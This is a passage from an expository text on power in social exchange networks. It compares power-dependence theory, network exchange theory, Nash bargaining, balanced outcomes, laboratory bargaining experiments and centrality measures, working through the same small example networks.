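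D has an advantage because it is needed for more deals than any other actor. In the deal between F1 and F2, each E can block the trade just as D can, and all three get the same share. D would lose its advantage if F1 and F2 could pass goods directly to each other, because the line would become a ring and no one would be an unavoidable go-between.

Economists call a go-between critical if it lies on every path between a buyer and a seller. In *Trading in Networks*, Choi, Galeotti and Goyal (2017) studied networks in which people set their own prices, as in supply chains and financial brokerage, and tested their model in the laboratory. Their experiments suggested that whether a trader is critical helps to explain prices, the division of the gains, and how efficiently people trade. Trade can be inefficient because several critical go-betweens may together charge more than a deal is worth. If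 E1, D and E2 each charge 10 points to pass on goods in a deal worth 24, F1 and F2 will not make the deal, and nobody gains anything.

People who can choose their links may avoid depending on a critical go-between. In *Brokerage rents and intermediation networks*, Choi, Goyal and Moisan (2023) let groups of 10, 50 and 100 people form their own networks. When only critical go-betweens earned money from other people's trades, the stable networks were interconnected cycles, which give traders more than one route, and earnings stayed fairly equal. Forming these alternative routes is a group-wide version of Emerson's search for new sources.

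Positive connection does not always favour the actor in the middle. Suppose a developer needs two plots of land, each with a different owner, for a project worth 24 points. One plot alone is worth nothing to the developer. If the developer pays 8 points for the first plot, the owner of the second can ask for nearly 24, because the 8 points are already spent and the developer still gains by buying at any price below 24. At that price, the developer loses points overall. The developer is at the centre of the network but needs both owners, while the owners don't need each other.

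*Inclusion and ordering* calls a position inclusively connected if, like the developer's, it must trade with two or more others before it benefits from any of them. The paper distinguishes this from ordering, in which trades must happen in a fixed sequence, as when a builder cannot pay for a roof before the walls are up. In its experiments on the two conditions together, the effect was stronger than the underlying theory had predicted.

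## Exclusion and the rival sociological theories of who gets more

In Bonacich's simulation, actors raise their offers after a round without a trade. This rule gives the Es an advantage, though it does not take into account how much one actor needs another. The sociologists David Willer and Barry Markovsky and their co-authors built a rival to power-dependence theory on the same idea. In their view, some actors in an exchange network have power because they are sure to trade while others may be excluded. Dijkstra (2007), in *The Effects of Externalities on Partner Choice and Payoffs in Exchange Networks*, describes exclusion as the most prominent influence on earnings in this mainly experimental field.

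Willer's general theory is called elementary theory, and the part that deals with trade is called network exchange theory. Emanuelson (2013), in *An Elementary Theory of Social Structure*, gives the theory's definition of exclusion. A network contains exclusion if, for some actor, the number of possible trading partners (N) is greater than the largest number of trades from which that actor can benefit (M). A seller with one DVD and three interested buyers has an N of 3 and an M of 1, so at least two buyers must be excluded.

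Suppose the seller and any buyer have $35 to divide. The buyers outbid each other, and the bidding stops when the seller gets $34 and the buyer keeps $1, the smallest possible gain.

### Counting paths

In a larger network it is harder to see who can leave out whom. In 1988, Markovsky, Willer and Travis Patton proposed the graph-theoretic power index, which scores a position by counting the paths that lead away from it. A partner, one step away, is an advantage. A partner's other partner, two steps away, is a disadvantage, because it competes for the same trade. A rival's other partner, three steps away, is an advantage again, because it may draw the rival off. The index therefore adds paths of odd length and subtracts paths of even length:

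p = m1 − m2 + m3 − m4 + …

Here m1 is the number of paths of length 1, m2 the number of paths of length 2, and so on. Paths of the same length count separately only if they share only their starting point. Shvydun's *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), an encyclopedia of such measures, gives the same formula but stops at length 8.

Without the 8-point link, the five-person network is a line from F1 through E1, D and E2 to F2.

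| Position | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 4 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

D and the Es each have two partners, but D has a rival for both of its partners, while each E has a rival for only one. The scores match the order that Cook and her co-authors found in 1983, with the Es ahead and D no better off than the Fs.

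The index cannot represent the 8-point link between F1 and F2, however, because the theory assumes that every pair has the same number of points to divide. If that link counted like the others, the line would become a ring and everybody would score 0. If it is left out, the index ranks the positions correctly but doesn't explain why the Es cannot ask for more than 20 points.

*Automated Theoretical Analysis of Exchange Networks* (Lovaglia, Skvoretz and colleagues, 1996) lists the theory's four axioms. The first is the formula, with the total divided by the number of trades an actor may make per round. The second is that an actor seeks trade with every partner whose score is lower than its own, or with its weakest partner if none scores lower. The third is that two actors can trade only if each seeks the other. The fourth is that the actor with the higher score gets more.

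In the five-person line, E1 seeks both D and F1, which score lower. D and F1 have only stronger partners, so each seeks its weakest partner. D's two partners score the same, so D seeks both. All four links survive, and E gets more than its partner in each. The theory also assumes that people adjust their offers as Bonacich's simulated actors do, and that everybody takes the best offer available.

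### Strong power and weak power

The five-person line is an example of strong power, in which some positions never go without a trade, the others can trade only with them, and at least one of the others must go without in every round. Here D, F1 and F2 compete for the two Es. Whoever is left out has a reason to offer more, so the theory predicts that the Es will eventually take nearly everything.

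People rarely go quite that far. Borch and Girard cite earlier experiments in which the middle person in a line of three earned about 23 of 24 points. They call the line of five "semi-strong" because its best-placed people earn only about three quarters of the points.

In the line of four, W–X–Y–Z, the index is 1 for everybody, so it indicates no strong power. But W and Z go without a trade if X and Y trade with each other. The theory assumes that each person chooses at random among possible partners. X picks Y half the time and Y picks X half the time, so they pick each other a quarter of the time. In every other case, W and Z both trade. X and Y therefore always trade, while W and Z each trade with probability 0.75.

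This kind of power is weak because it limits itself. If W and Z offer more than an even split, X and Y prefer trading with them to trading with each other. Nobody is then excluded, so W and Z have no reason to raise their offers further. Emanuelson (2005), in *Improving the Precision and Parsimony of Network Exchange Theory*, compared early and late rounds in eight weak-power networks and found no significant change in what the better-placed people earned. The Es' advantage in 1983, by contrast, kept growing.

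The chance of going without a trade does not by itself separate strong power from weak power. In a line of seven, the 1996 paper gives the middle person a 0.92 chance of a trade and that person's two neighbours a 0.76 chance. This gap is smaller than in the line of four, yet the paper classes the line of seven as strong. The classification fits the index scores along the line, which are 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0. But the middle person, despite a high score, can still go without if both neighbours trade outwards, so Borch and Girard class the same network as weak. In their experiment, the people next to the ends earned less than those in the same position in the line of five, but more than those in the line of four. Earnings therefore vary by degree, and dividing networks into two kinds loses some of that information.

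Strong power also depends on how many links a network has. Van Assen (2010), in *The incidence of strong power in complex exchange networks*, simulated networks of up to 144 people. Strong power was frequent in networks with few links, especially where some people had only one possible partner and where a person's partners were not linked to each other. It disappeared in networks with many links, except those of buyers and sellers, where buyers cannot trade with buyers.

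### A network that the index could not classify

Seven years after Markovsky, Willer and Patton published the index, the sociologist Noah Friedkin found a five-person network for which it fails. P can trade only with Q. Q can also trade with R1, R2 and S, and S can also trade with R1 and R2. The index gives Q a score of 4, S a score of 3, and P and both Rs a score of 0.

The Rs have only stronger partners, so under the second axiom they choose the weaker one, S. S prefers the Rs to Q. The network then splits into the pair P–Q and the line R1–S–R2. In these smaller networks Q scores 1 and S scores 2, so Q is now the weaker partner and the Rs switch to Q. After the next calculation they switch back to S, and the cycle repeats endlessly.

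Lovaglia and his co-authors revised the axiom so that an actor with only stronger partners seeks all of them, whatever their scores. A low-scoring actor loses nearly everything to a higher-scoring partner, so it matters little to R1 whether that partner scores 3 or 4. Both Rs then seek both Q and S, and the network is classified as strong power, as Markovsky's computer simulation had suggested. But the revised axiom soon failed for other networks too, and they ended up with seven rules for breaking networks into parts.

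The number of repairs is a reason to doubt the theory, but its proponents also developed a separate procedure that uses only the probabilities of finding a trade. It agreed with the repaired index on every network of up to six people and on all 105 seven-person networks they had checked.

Borch and Girard use a simpler test, which checks whether any sequence of trades could leave a given person out. The five-person line allows three complete sets of trades, which leave out F1, D and F2 respectively, and none leaves out an E. The test does not give exact probabilities, but it works in networks of any size, while Emanuelson put the practical limit for computing the probabilities at about 15 people.

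### Resistance: from who gets more to how much

The index ranks positions but does not say how many points each will earn. Resistance theory, another part of elementary theory, supplies the numbers. A bargainer wants the best possible deal but also wants to avoid ending up without one. Let Pmax be the best a person can hope for, Pcon what the person expects if the talks fail, and P the share on offer. The person's resistance to that share is:

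R = (Pmax − P) / (P − Pcon)

Resistance rises as the offer falls, because the person is further from the best outcome and has less to lose by refusing. The theory predicts that two people agree where their resistances are equal. If two people are dividing 24 points and have nobody else to trade with, each has a Pmax of 24 and a Pcon of 0. At 12 points each, both have a resistance of 1, so the theory predicts an equal split.

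In a network, the chance of finding a trade changes both expectations. Emanuelson sets Pcon at 12 points, half of the total, multiplied by that chance, and Pmax at 12 points more than Pcon. In the line of four, X always finds a trade, so X's Pcon is 12 and X's Pmax is 24. W's chance is 0.75, so W's Pcon is 9 and W's Pmax is 21. Their resistances are equal if X gets 13.5 points and W gets 10.5:

X: (24 − 13.5) / (13.5 − 12) = 7

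W: (21 − 10.5) / (10.5 − 9) = 7

With these values for Pmax, the formula gives each person what they expect without the deal, plus half of what remains. X and W expect 12 and 9, which leaves 3 points, so each gets an additional 1.5. Pcon is an estimate of what a person would get by breaking off the talks, assuming an even split with somebody else if anyone is available.

### Expected values

Friedkin's own theory predicts each person's earnings by averaging what they would earn in each set of trades a round could produce, weighted by that set's probability. Borch and Girard report that, under the theory, D trades with a probability of 0.58 in the five-person line and each F with 0.71. If D and the Fs all got 6 points whenever they traded, D would average about 3.5 points per round and each F about 4.3. D's middle position is therefore a slight disadvantage.

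The probabilities are hard to predict. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the model was the most accurate then available if it used the frequencies of trades observed in an experiment. It could not yet predict those frequencies, so it needed some of the results to predict the rest. In the 1995 version that Borch and Girard describe, Friedkin solved this problem with a repeated calculation. The gain that two people can expect from trading with each other, compared with what they can get elsewhere, determines how likely they are to trade. Those probabilities determine how dependent each is on the other, and so how they divide the points. The division changes the gains, and the calculation repeats until nothing changes.

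### Contests between the theories

In the 1990s, researchers began to compare the theories' predictions on the same networks. Skvoretz and Willer (1993), in *Exclusion and Power*, tested four of them: resistance theory, expected value theory, equidependence (from power-dependence theory), and the core (from game theory).

Lovaglia, Skvoretz and colleagues (1995), in *Negotiated exchanges in social networks*, extended network exchange theory to predict exact earnings. They got the best fit from a version of the resistance formula that also favoured people with more partners than their opponent. The 1993 and 1995 papers drew on some of the same data, so the second was not a fully independent test. In 1997, the sociologist Peter Burke compared eight models and found that the version without the adjustment for number of partners fit better, with an average error of 1.6 points instead of 2.1.

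Emanuelson tried to settle the matter in 2005 with data from eight weak-power networks, five of them new. Students bargained over 24 points on computers that showed them the whole network, and changed positions during the session to even out individual differences. She compared three versions of the resistance formula: the plain one, the one that counts partners, and one that squares the chance of finding a trade. Four of the networks are shown here, with the points earned by the better-placed person.

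| Network | Observed | Plain | Counting partners | Squared chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of four | 13.58 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Triangle with a fourth person attached to one corner | 14.41 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 15.8 |
| Square with one diagonal | 12.80 | 12.9 | 13.6 | 13.7 |
| Six people, two of whom could trade twice | 15.29 | 13.3 | 16.3 | 14.4 |

Across all the networks, the plain formula's predictions were off by an average of 0.49 points, compared with 1.11 for the version that counts partners and 1.19 for the squared version. The plain formula was least accurate in the network of six, which can split into two strong-power networks in the middle of a round and so may fall outside the scope of all three formulas. She also compared well-placed people who had different numbers of partners. Those with relatively more partners earned significantly more in only one of three comparisons,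 which is further evidence that the number of partners is a poor guide to power.

In 2008, Willer and Emanuelson compared ten theories on seven of these networks. Elementary theory was the most precise, followed by a new, simpler model that combined Friedkin's probabilities with the resistance formula. As a baseline, they also predicted 12 points for everybody. That prediction missed by 1.28 points on average and would have ranked just below the middle, so several published theories did worse than a guess of equal shares. Elementary theory's average error was less than a quarter as large. Power-dependence theory and expected value theory predicted amounts less exactly, but unlike the equal guess, they ranked many of the power differences across networks correctly.

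These tests are good evidence that the plain resistance formula predicts earnings well in small weak-power networks. But Willer founded the winning theory, and Emanuelson belongs to the same research programme, so a replication by outsiders would be stronger evidence. The better-placed person in these networks also earned only one to three points above an even split. And predicting earnings precisely does not show that people bargain by comparing resistances, since any theory that splits the surplus over the same fallbacks predicts the same earnings.

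Bonacich objected more broadly that the results of social science experiments depend on culture, which would make tests of exact amounts meaningless. Willer and Emanuelson replied that experiments on exchange and coercion had produced similar results in the United States and communist Poland. This is fair evidence against a large cultural effect, but it covers only two countries.

### Whether exclusion is a rival to dependence

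Emerson's second determinant of dependence is availability elsewhere. The chance of finding another trade measures this availability, and in the resistance formula it sets what a person can fall back on. Where everybody can trade once and every link has the same value, exclusion is a more exact version of Emerson's availability. Willer's group deserves credit for the exactness, because Emerson did not specify how to measure availability in a network, and the group's rules can be shown to be wrong, as the index was on Friedkin's network.

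Elementary theory also recognizes sources of power other than exclusion. One is inclusion, which puts the developer who needs two plots at a disadvantage. Emanuelson's example is a film director who needs three actors and has only three to choose from, so the last to sign is in the strongest position. If the director needs only two of the three and can hire no more, the actors compete for the parts and the director has the advantage. Emerson's theory would explain the change in the same way, because the third actor makes each of the others replaceable.

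The two theories do differ about the town lender. The lender can serve every household, so its N equals its M and it excludes nobody. This is null connection, and elementary theory predicts that each deal will go as it would between two isolated people. For the $1,000 roof loan, the resistance formula gives a fee of about $500 if the lender's costs are negligible. In Emerson's theory, the lender still has the advantage, because the household wants a sound roof far more than a lender with a hundred borrowers wants one more fee.

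This disagreement comes from Emerson's other determinant of dependence, how much each side wants what the other supplies. The index leaves it out, and the standard experiments hold it constant by giving every pair the same number of points. When Molm and her co-authors varied it, they found that it mattered about as much as the number of alternative partners. A defender of elementary theory could reply that the formula can measure Pmax and Pcon by how much the money matters to each side instead of in dollars. The fee would then rise above $500, but only because the formula would include the part of Emerson's theory that exclusion was supposed to replace.

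## Bargaining solutions from economics and computer science

The resistance formula gives each person what they expect to get without the deal, plus half of what remains. Economists had arrived at this rule by another route. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two people who can divide a sum v if they agree. If their outside options are a and b, the first person gets:

a + ½(v − a − b)

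The second gets b plus the same half. If a and b together exceed v, no deal is worth making for the two. Rong and Tang note that when the payoffs are in money, this division is the rule of splitting the difference, which Aristotle discussed.

In the town with two lenders, the household's outside option on the $1,000 roof loan is worth $600, and the local lender's is worth nothing. Nash's rule splits the remaining $400 equally, so the household gets $800 and the local lender gets a $200 fee.

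Nash took the outside options as given. In a network, E1's outside option in bargaining with D depends on what F1 would accept, which depends on what F2 would accept. The economist Sharon Rochford (1984), writing about markets of buyers and sellers, and the sociologists Karen Cook and Toshio Yamagishi (1992) both dealt with this circularity by looking for a set of deals in which every pair's split is correct given all the other splits.

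### Stable and balanced outcomes

An outcome consists of a set of trades, with nobody in more than one, and a number of points for each person. Two people who trade divide exactly the points on their link, and anyone without a trade gets nothing. Let w(i, j) be the points on the link between i and j, and x(i) the points i gets. The outcome is stable if, for every link:

x(i) + x(j) ≥ w(i, j)

If the sum were smaller for some link, those two people could trade and both do better. In game theory, the core is the set of payoffs that no group can improve on by acting alone. In these networks, the core is the same as the set of stable payoffs.

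Stability says little about an isolated pair, since any division of 24 points between two people with nobody else to trade with is stable. Balance narrows this down. Let o(i) be i's outside option, the most that i could keep by luring away another neighbour k and paying k what k gets now. That is the largest value of w(i, k) − x(k), or zero if no such value is positive. A stable outcome is balanced if, for every pair that trades:

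x(i) − o(i) = x(j) − o(j)

Each side of this equation is what one person would lose if the deal fell through. Cook and Yamagishi interpret that loss as the person's dependence on the partner, so their version of the theory is called equidependence. Emerson's balancing operations change people's wants or alternatives, whereas in equidependence theory the split adjusts. The stronger person takes more points until both have the same amount to lose, so a balanced outcome can be very unequal.

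In a line of three people, A, B and C, with 24 points on each link, C gets nothing if B trades with A. Stability requires B and C to have at least 24 points between them, so B must get all 24, and A gets nothing despite trading. Balance does not narrow the outcome further, because only one division is stable.

In a line of four, W, X, Y and Z, the only stable set of trades pairs W with X and Y with Z. Stability then requires only that X and Y together get at least 24 points, so X could get everything and Y nothing, or the reverse. To find the balanced division, suppose Y gets 16 points from Z. X could offer Y the same amount and keep 8, so X's outside option is 8, while W's is zero. X and W split the remaining 16 points evenly, which gives X 16 and W 8, and each would lose 8 points if their deal failed. The same calculation for the other pair gives Y 16, as assumed.

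### The five-person network has no stable outcome

Without the 8-point link between F1 and F2, the five-person network is a line with one stable division, in which E1 and E2 each get 24 points and the others get nothing. Suppose F1 goes without a trade. E1 must then get 24 points, or F1 and E1 could both do better together. That leaves E1's partner D with nothing, so E2 must also get 24, or D and E2 could both do better together. The result is the same if D or F2 goes without a trade.

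With the 8-point link, F1 and F2 would each prefer 4 points to nothing, so this outcome is no longer stable, and neither is any other. In a stable outcome, the two people on each link must together earn at least what the link is worth. The network has four links worth 24 points and one worth 8, for a total of 104. Each person is on exactly two links, so adding the five conditions counts everybody's points twice. Everyone's combined points must therefore be at least 52, but two trades can earn at most 48.

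Only one set of demands meets all five conditions and adds up to exactly 52, with 20 points for each E and 4 each for D, F1 and F2. In 1983, Cook and her colleagues gave this as the limit of the Es' advantage. Whoever goes without a trade bears the 4-point shortfall, and so has a reason to offer an E more than 20. An E can't keep getting more than 20 either, because the Fs then trade with each other.

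The 8-point link would prevent a stable outcome even if it were worth much less. If it were worth 1 point, the demands would add up to 48.5, and there would again be no stable outcome. A 1-point link would hardly change how people bargain, so earnings can follow a pattern even without a stable outcome, as the Es' lead in 1983 shows.

### When a balanced outcome exists and how to find it

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos (2008), in *Balanced outcomes in social exchange networks*, showed which networks have balanced outcomes and gave a fast method for finding those outcomes. A network has a balanced outcome exactly when it has a stable one. One can check for a stable outcome by supposing that people can divide their single trade among several partners, for example half with one and half with another. If the group could earn more by dividing trades than with whole trades,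 no stable outcome exists. The five-person network has no stable outcome, because half a trade on every link earns 52 points, compared with 48 for whole trades.

Networks in which buyers trade only with sellers always pass this test, because fractions never help in them. A network can fail only if it contains a ring with an odd number of people, such as a triangle or the ring of five here. Bayati, Borgs and colleagues point out in *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks* (2018) that both results of Kleinberg and Tardos also follow from older work in economics on cooperative games.

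The method for finding a balanced outcome first picks the set of trades that earns the most points in total. It then calculates slack, the amount by which an outcome satisfies a stability condition. In the line of four, the slack between X and Y is their combined points minus 24. Each person also has slack against not trading, which equals their own points. A computer looks for the division that makes the smallest slack as large as possible. W's slack, Z's slack and the slack between X and Y always add up to 24, so the smallest is largest when all three are 8. W and Z then get 8 points each, and X and Y get 16 each.

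Larger networks take several stages. After each stage, the method fixes the shares of the people with the smallest slack and repeats the calculation for the rest. *A Natural Dynamics for Bargaining on Exchange Networks* describes the four shapes that the groups fixed at each stage can take. The shares are unique for three of these shapes. In the fourth, a ring in which every second link is a trade, one person's share can vary and determines the others' shares.

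### How bargainers might get there

Participants in a laboratory don't solve a series of optimisation problems between offers, so the method doesn't show that people would reach a balanced outcome. Rochford, and Cook and Yamagishi, described a simpler process in which partners are already fixed and each pair in turn redivides its points by Nash's rule, with outside options calculated from everyone else's current shares.

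Suppose everybody in the line of four starts at 12. X could get Y to switch partners and still keep 12, so X's share rises to 18 and W's falls to 6. Y's outside option is now 6, so Y goes to 15. X then goes to 16.5, Y to 15.75, and X to 16.125. X's and Y's shares approach 16 and may never reach it exactly. *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks* proves that this process leads to a balanced outcome from any starting point if one exists with the given partners, but its bound on the time required grows exponentially with the size of the network.

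The process also settles in networks that have no balanced outcome. If E1 trades with F1 and E2 with F2 in the five-person network, each E ends up with 21⅓ points and each F with 2⅔. D gets nothing. D and either E would both gain from trading with each other, but they can't because partners are fixed.

*A Natural Dynamics* presents a model without this restriction. Each person tells each neighbour the best offer they currently have from anyone else, then offers that neighbour Nash's split based on both their figures. Everybody then moves their own figures part of the way towards the new offers. People choose partners only after the offers have settled. Bayati and colleagues proved that the offers approach a balanced outcome, where one exists, in a time that hardly depends on the size of the network. They argue that a realistic model needs this property, since negotiating over a house should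 not take longer in a bigger town.

In the five-person network, the model has a resting point at a 20–4 split. F1 offers E1 20 points and E2 offers D 4. These outside options add up to the full 24 points that E1 and D could divide, so D offers E1 20 and E1 offers D 4. F1 and F2 each have an offer of 4 from an E, and they offer each other 4. Nobody has a reason to change an offer, though one of the five will end up without a trade.

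Bayati and colleagues' model assumes that people report their best offers truthfully, although someone who exaggerates would get a better split. They also found that the speed of the process depends on an even division of the surplus. If sellers regularly take slightly more than half, the process can take exponentially long.

### Testing a threat by removing the link

Rong and Tang did not find X's threat against W credible, and in 2026 they proposed an alternative to balance called the credible bargaining solution. Each pair's outside options are what the two would get in a stable outcome of the network without their link. The pair then splits the surplus by Nash's rule, and the whole outcome must also be stable. In the line of four, X's outside option without W is zero, so everybody gets 12.

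They proved that every network of buyers and sellers has such a solution. Giving each person the average of the highest and lowest points they get in any stable outcome always produces one. In the line of four, each person gets the average of 24 and 0, which is 12. If all links have the same value, a pair splits evenly when its link belongs to every set of trades that earns the most. Other pairs can have any stable division, so the solution still allows a wide range of divisions in a ring of four.

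The two ideas' predictions differ more in the line of six. In a balanced outcome, persons 3 and 4, in the middle, split evenly. Person 2 could lure person 3 away and keep 12 points, so person 2 gets those 12 plus half of the remaining 12, for a total of 18. But if person 2 broke off with person 1, person 2 would be at the end of a line of five, and that position earns nothing in a stable outcome. Rong and Tang's solution therefore gives person 2 only 12. The table compares both predictions with the points that people beside the ends earned in the experiments that Borch and Girard reported.

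| People in the line | Points earned | Balanced outcome | Credible bargaining solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.1 | 16 | 12 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 24 | 24 |
| 6 | 12.4 | 18 | 12 |
| 7 | 16.4 | 24 | 24 |

For the line of four, the observed figure falls about halfway between the two predictions. The balanced solution predicts that people earn more in the line of six than in the line of four, but they earned less, so the six-person result favours Rong and Tang. Rong and Tang did not test their solution on people, and these are a few small samples, but the balanced prediction for the line of six is off by nearly a quarter of the points. The two theories make the same predictions for the lines of five and seven, which are about 7 points too high.

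In the line of three, Rong and Tang's definition lets B claim any stable division with C, including all 24 points, as the outside option against A. This is awkward because B and C have only each other once the link between A and B is removed, and two isolated people would normally split evenly. But if B could count on only 12 points from C, Nash's rule would give B 18 in the deal with A, and the outcome would not be stable.

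### What repetition does to the core

Repeated rounds are one possible explanation for the low earnings in the odd lines. Whitmeyer (1997), in *Applying General Equilibrium Analysis & Game Theory to Exchange Networks*, objected that earlier applications of the core treated each round as a separate game, although the same people bargain many times. If A and C in the line of three take turns staying out, B has only one possible partner in any round. Every division is then stable, including one that gives B nothing. In the line of five, D, F1 and F2 could each stay out one round in three. Nobody in the line of four has to stay out, so repetition makes no difference there.

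Whitmeyer concluded that a network's structure doesn't limit outcomes to a narrow range and that the rest depends on people's strategies. His wider core contains the experimental results, but also almost every other outcome. The turn-taking is also fragile. He ruled out lasting pacts between two people because nothing would enforce them, but A and C have no binding agreement either, and A can gain by coming back early with a slightly better offer.

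### Models with explicit rules of bargaining

Stable and balanced outcomes are possible end points of bargaining, but they do not specify who makes offers or when. Noncooperative models specify these rules and predict what self-interested players would do. In Margarida Corominas-Bosch's model (2004), all sellers make offers at once, and buyers accept or refuse. Buyers make the next round of offers, and the two sides continue to alternate. Delay reduces the sum to divide, and pairs who agree leave the market.

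Her result divides a network into parts. If one side of a part has fewer people, that short side gets everything. If the numbers match and everybody can find a partner, the two sides split roughly evenly. In the line of five, the two Es are the short side, and D and the Fs are the long side. In the line of four, everybody can trade, so X has no advantage over W, as Rong and Tang also predict.

Mihai Manea's 2011 model repeatedly picks a linked pair at random and lets one of the two propose a split. When they agree, new players take their places, so a shortage of partners persists, but nobody risks losing the chance to trade by waiting. In the line of five, the model predicts that patient players split 24 points 14.4 to 9.6 in favour of the Es, a ratio of 3 to 2, because three people depend on two. The 14.4 is closer than a prediction of 24 to the 17.5 points that people in the E positions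 earned. For the line of three, however, the model gives the middle person only 16, while people in that position earned about 23.

In later work with Dilip Abreu, Manea kept the random pairing but had players leave permanently once they reached an agreement. As Rong and Tang summarise the result, payoffs can then be very unequal even among people who could all find a partner. The bargaining rules can therefore matter as much as the network, and laboratory results are needed to help judge which rules are realistic.

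### Adding one link to a market of seven

Charness, Corominas-Bosch and Frechette (2005), in *Bargaining and Network Structure*, tested the division into parts with 105 students in Barcelona. Each of the 15 sessions had four sellers and three buyers. Sellers 1 and 2 could trade only with buyer A. Sellers 3 and 4 could each trade with buyers B and C. In some sessions one of these four links was missing, which made a line of four. A pair had 2,500 points to divide in the first round and 100 fewer in each later round, and anyone without a trade got 200. Everybody could see the network and all the offers. Students changed positions between periods but stayed in their original group of three or four.

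After four periods the experimenters added one link between the groups. A link between buyer A and seller 3 should change nothing, because sellers 1 and 2 already compete for A, so A has no reason to pay seller 3 a decent price. A link between seller 2 and buyer B should change a great deal, because it joins all seven people into a single part with four sellers and three buyers, leaving one seller unable to trade. Seller 2 can now undercut sellers 3 and 4, and the competition should spread until every seller is down to 200.

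The table gives the range of average points across positions and versions of the network, for agreements in the first round.

| Added link and position | Before | After | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer A to seller 3: buyers B and C | 1,108–1,279 | 1,175–1,248 | 1,200 |
| Buyer A to seller 3: sellers 3 and 4 | 1,082–1,333 | 1,252–1,327 | 1,300 |
| Seller 2 to buyer B: buyers B and C | 1,122–1,294 | 1,374–1,537 | 2,300 |
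| Seller 2 to buyer B: sellers 3 and 4 | 1,119–1,262 | 729–934 | 200 |

The link that should not have mattered made little difference, and the other link moved earnings in the predicted direction, even for people it did not connect. In a comparison of whole sessions, the difference between the two kinds of link was significant at p = 0.002. But buyers B and C made only about a fifth of the predicted gain, and Charness and colleagues rejected nine of the 11 exact predictions they tested. Most earnings were still moving towards the predicted values at the end, so more periods might have narrowed the gap.

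In the first four periods of the sessions with a line of four, the two people in the middle averaged 1,261 to 1,333 points and those at the ends 1,082 to 1,122. With a fallback of 200 points, the balanced outcome would be 1,600 for the middle and 900 for the ends. Corominas-Bosch's model predicts 1,300 for whoever offers first in each pair and 1,200 for the other. Earnings were much closer to her prediction, but people with a single partner earned less than it predicts. Charness and colleagues suggest that having only one partner makes people nervous. They also found that buyers were less willing to accept an offer if people previously in the same position had received more.

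In five cases the first round happened to leave a five-person line after the second kind of link. The two people on the short side then got 72% of the points on average, or about 17 out of 24. This is almost the same share as in the five-person lines of the sociologists' experiments, which used a quite different procedure.

### Thirty-six people at once

The experiments so far had at most seven people in a network. In *A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks*, Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues (2010) put 36 people into one network at a time and ran 54 one-minute games. Every link was worth $2. In some networks each person could close only one deal, and in others the limits ranged up to several deals. Players saw the offers made to them, as well as each neighbour's number of partners, deal limit and best current offer.

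The participants closed 1,271 deals, of which 423 were equal splits. The average split was about 60 to 40. In three of the networks, balance predicts at least 30 deals in which one side takes almost everything, because a person with two neighbours who have no other partner can make them compete. Only 10 deals gave one side more than 90%, and almost all of these were between someone with one partner and someone with five or six.

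The direction of the effects matched the theories much better. In networks with one deal per person, people's shares rose with their number of partners (a correlation of 0.59) and fell with the number of partners their neighbours had (−0.60). To test more distant effects, Chakraborty and colleagues built a network with two groups of three positions that looked the same to the people in them. Everyone in both groups had six partners, each of whom had seven. But one group's partners had neighbours with nobody else to trade with, who would accept poor terms. People in that group got 35% of a deal on average, compared with 57% in the other group. The difference was significant (p = 0.027) and in the direction expected from both exclusion and equidependence. Equidependence gives no exact figure for that network, because the network has no stable outcome.

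Limits on the number of deals also mattered. In one network, where everyone had the same number of partners, people who could close only one deal got 57% when trading with people who could close three. In a preliminary session, nobody was excluded because there was no limit on deals, and 82% of the splits were equal.

Balance also predicts that the group will make as many trades as possible. The players made 92% of the maximum number of trades, about as many as a program that closed available deals at random. In 36 of the 54 games, at least one linked pair could still have traded when time ran out. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute more than half of the lost money to such pairs, who presumably couldn't agree on a split in time. The students in Charness and colleagues' experiment, who had several rounds and could see everything, earned 96% of the possible total.

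Time pressure may not be the only reason for missed trades. Agranov and Elliott (2021), in *Commitment and (in) Efficiency*, studied three small markets with patient bargainers and full information, in which an equal division was possible and efficient. In two of them, people still often ended up with the wrong partners. This fits models in which players respond only to the current state of the market, not its history. Theories that start from the best set of trades assume that such mismatches do not occur.

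Exclusion also matters when bargaining has no fixed order of offers. In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, Lu and Stancsics (2024) let three people, one of them indispensable, form a coalition and divide the gains as they liked. Payoffs rose with bargaining power only when leaving out one of the other two players was a credible threat. Payoffs were also less unequal than cooperative game theory predicted.

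## Centrality measures and when they track power

Theories of exclusion and bargaining are hard to apply to large networks, so researchers who study hundreds of companies usually calculate centrality scores instead. These rank the nodes of a network by how connected they are or how much they lie between other nodes. Most need only a list of links, but the best-known ones rank power incorrectly in the five-person network.

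### Four standard measures

The table counts only the 24-point links, as Cook and her co-authors did when they compared centrality with earnings.

| Measure | Definition | D | E | F | What it assumes moves along the links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Number of neighbours | 2 | 2 | 1 | Something that goes one step and stops, such as a favour |
| Closeness | Number of other people, divided by the sum of the distances to them | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.40 | News that takes the shortest route to everybody |
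| Betweenness | Number of pairs whose shortest path runs through the node | 4 | 3 | 0 | Goods that travel between every pair by the shortest route |
| Eigenvector | A score proportional to the sum of the neighbours' scores (with F set to 1) | 2 | 1.73 | 1 | Reputation or influence that spreads from neighbour to neighbour |

D ranks highest on closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality, and ties with the Es on degree. But in the 1983 experiment, the Es did best and D did about as badly as the Fs.

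The three measures that favour D assume that whatever arrives over one link can go on over the next, as it can under positive connection. For example, a message that E1 sends to D can reach E2 and then F2. Nothing passes through D this way under the rule of one trade per round. These measures do better where their assumption holds. *Power and Centrality* (Bonacich, 1987) cites several older experiments in which people could communicate only along certain channels, and the most central person typically became the leader.

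Even where things do pass through intermediaries, betweenness can mislead, because it counts how often a node lies on the shortest route and ignores how much worse the alternatives are. Suppose a town has two bridges, and one is a minute quicker for every journey across the river. Every shortest route uses that bridge, but if its owner charged a toll, most drivers would use the other one.

### One formula for both kinds of network

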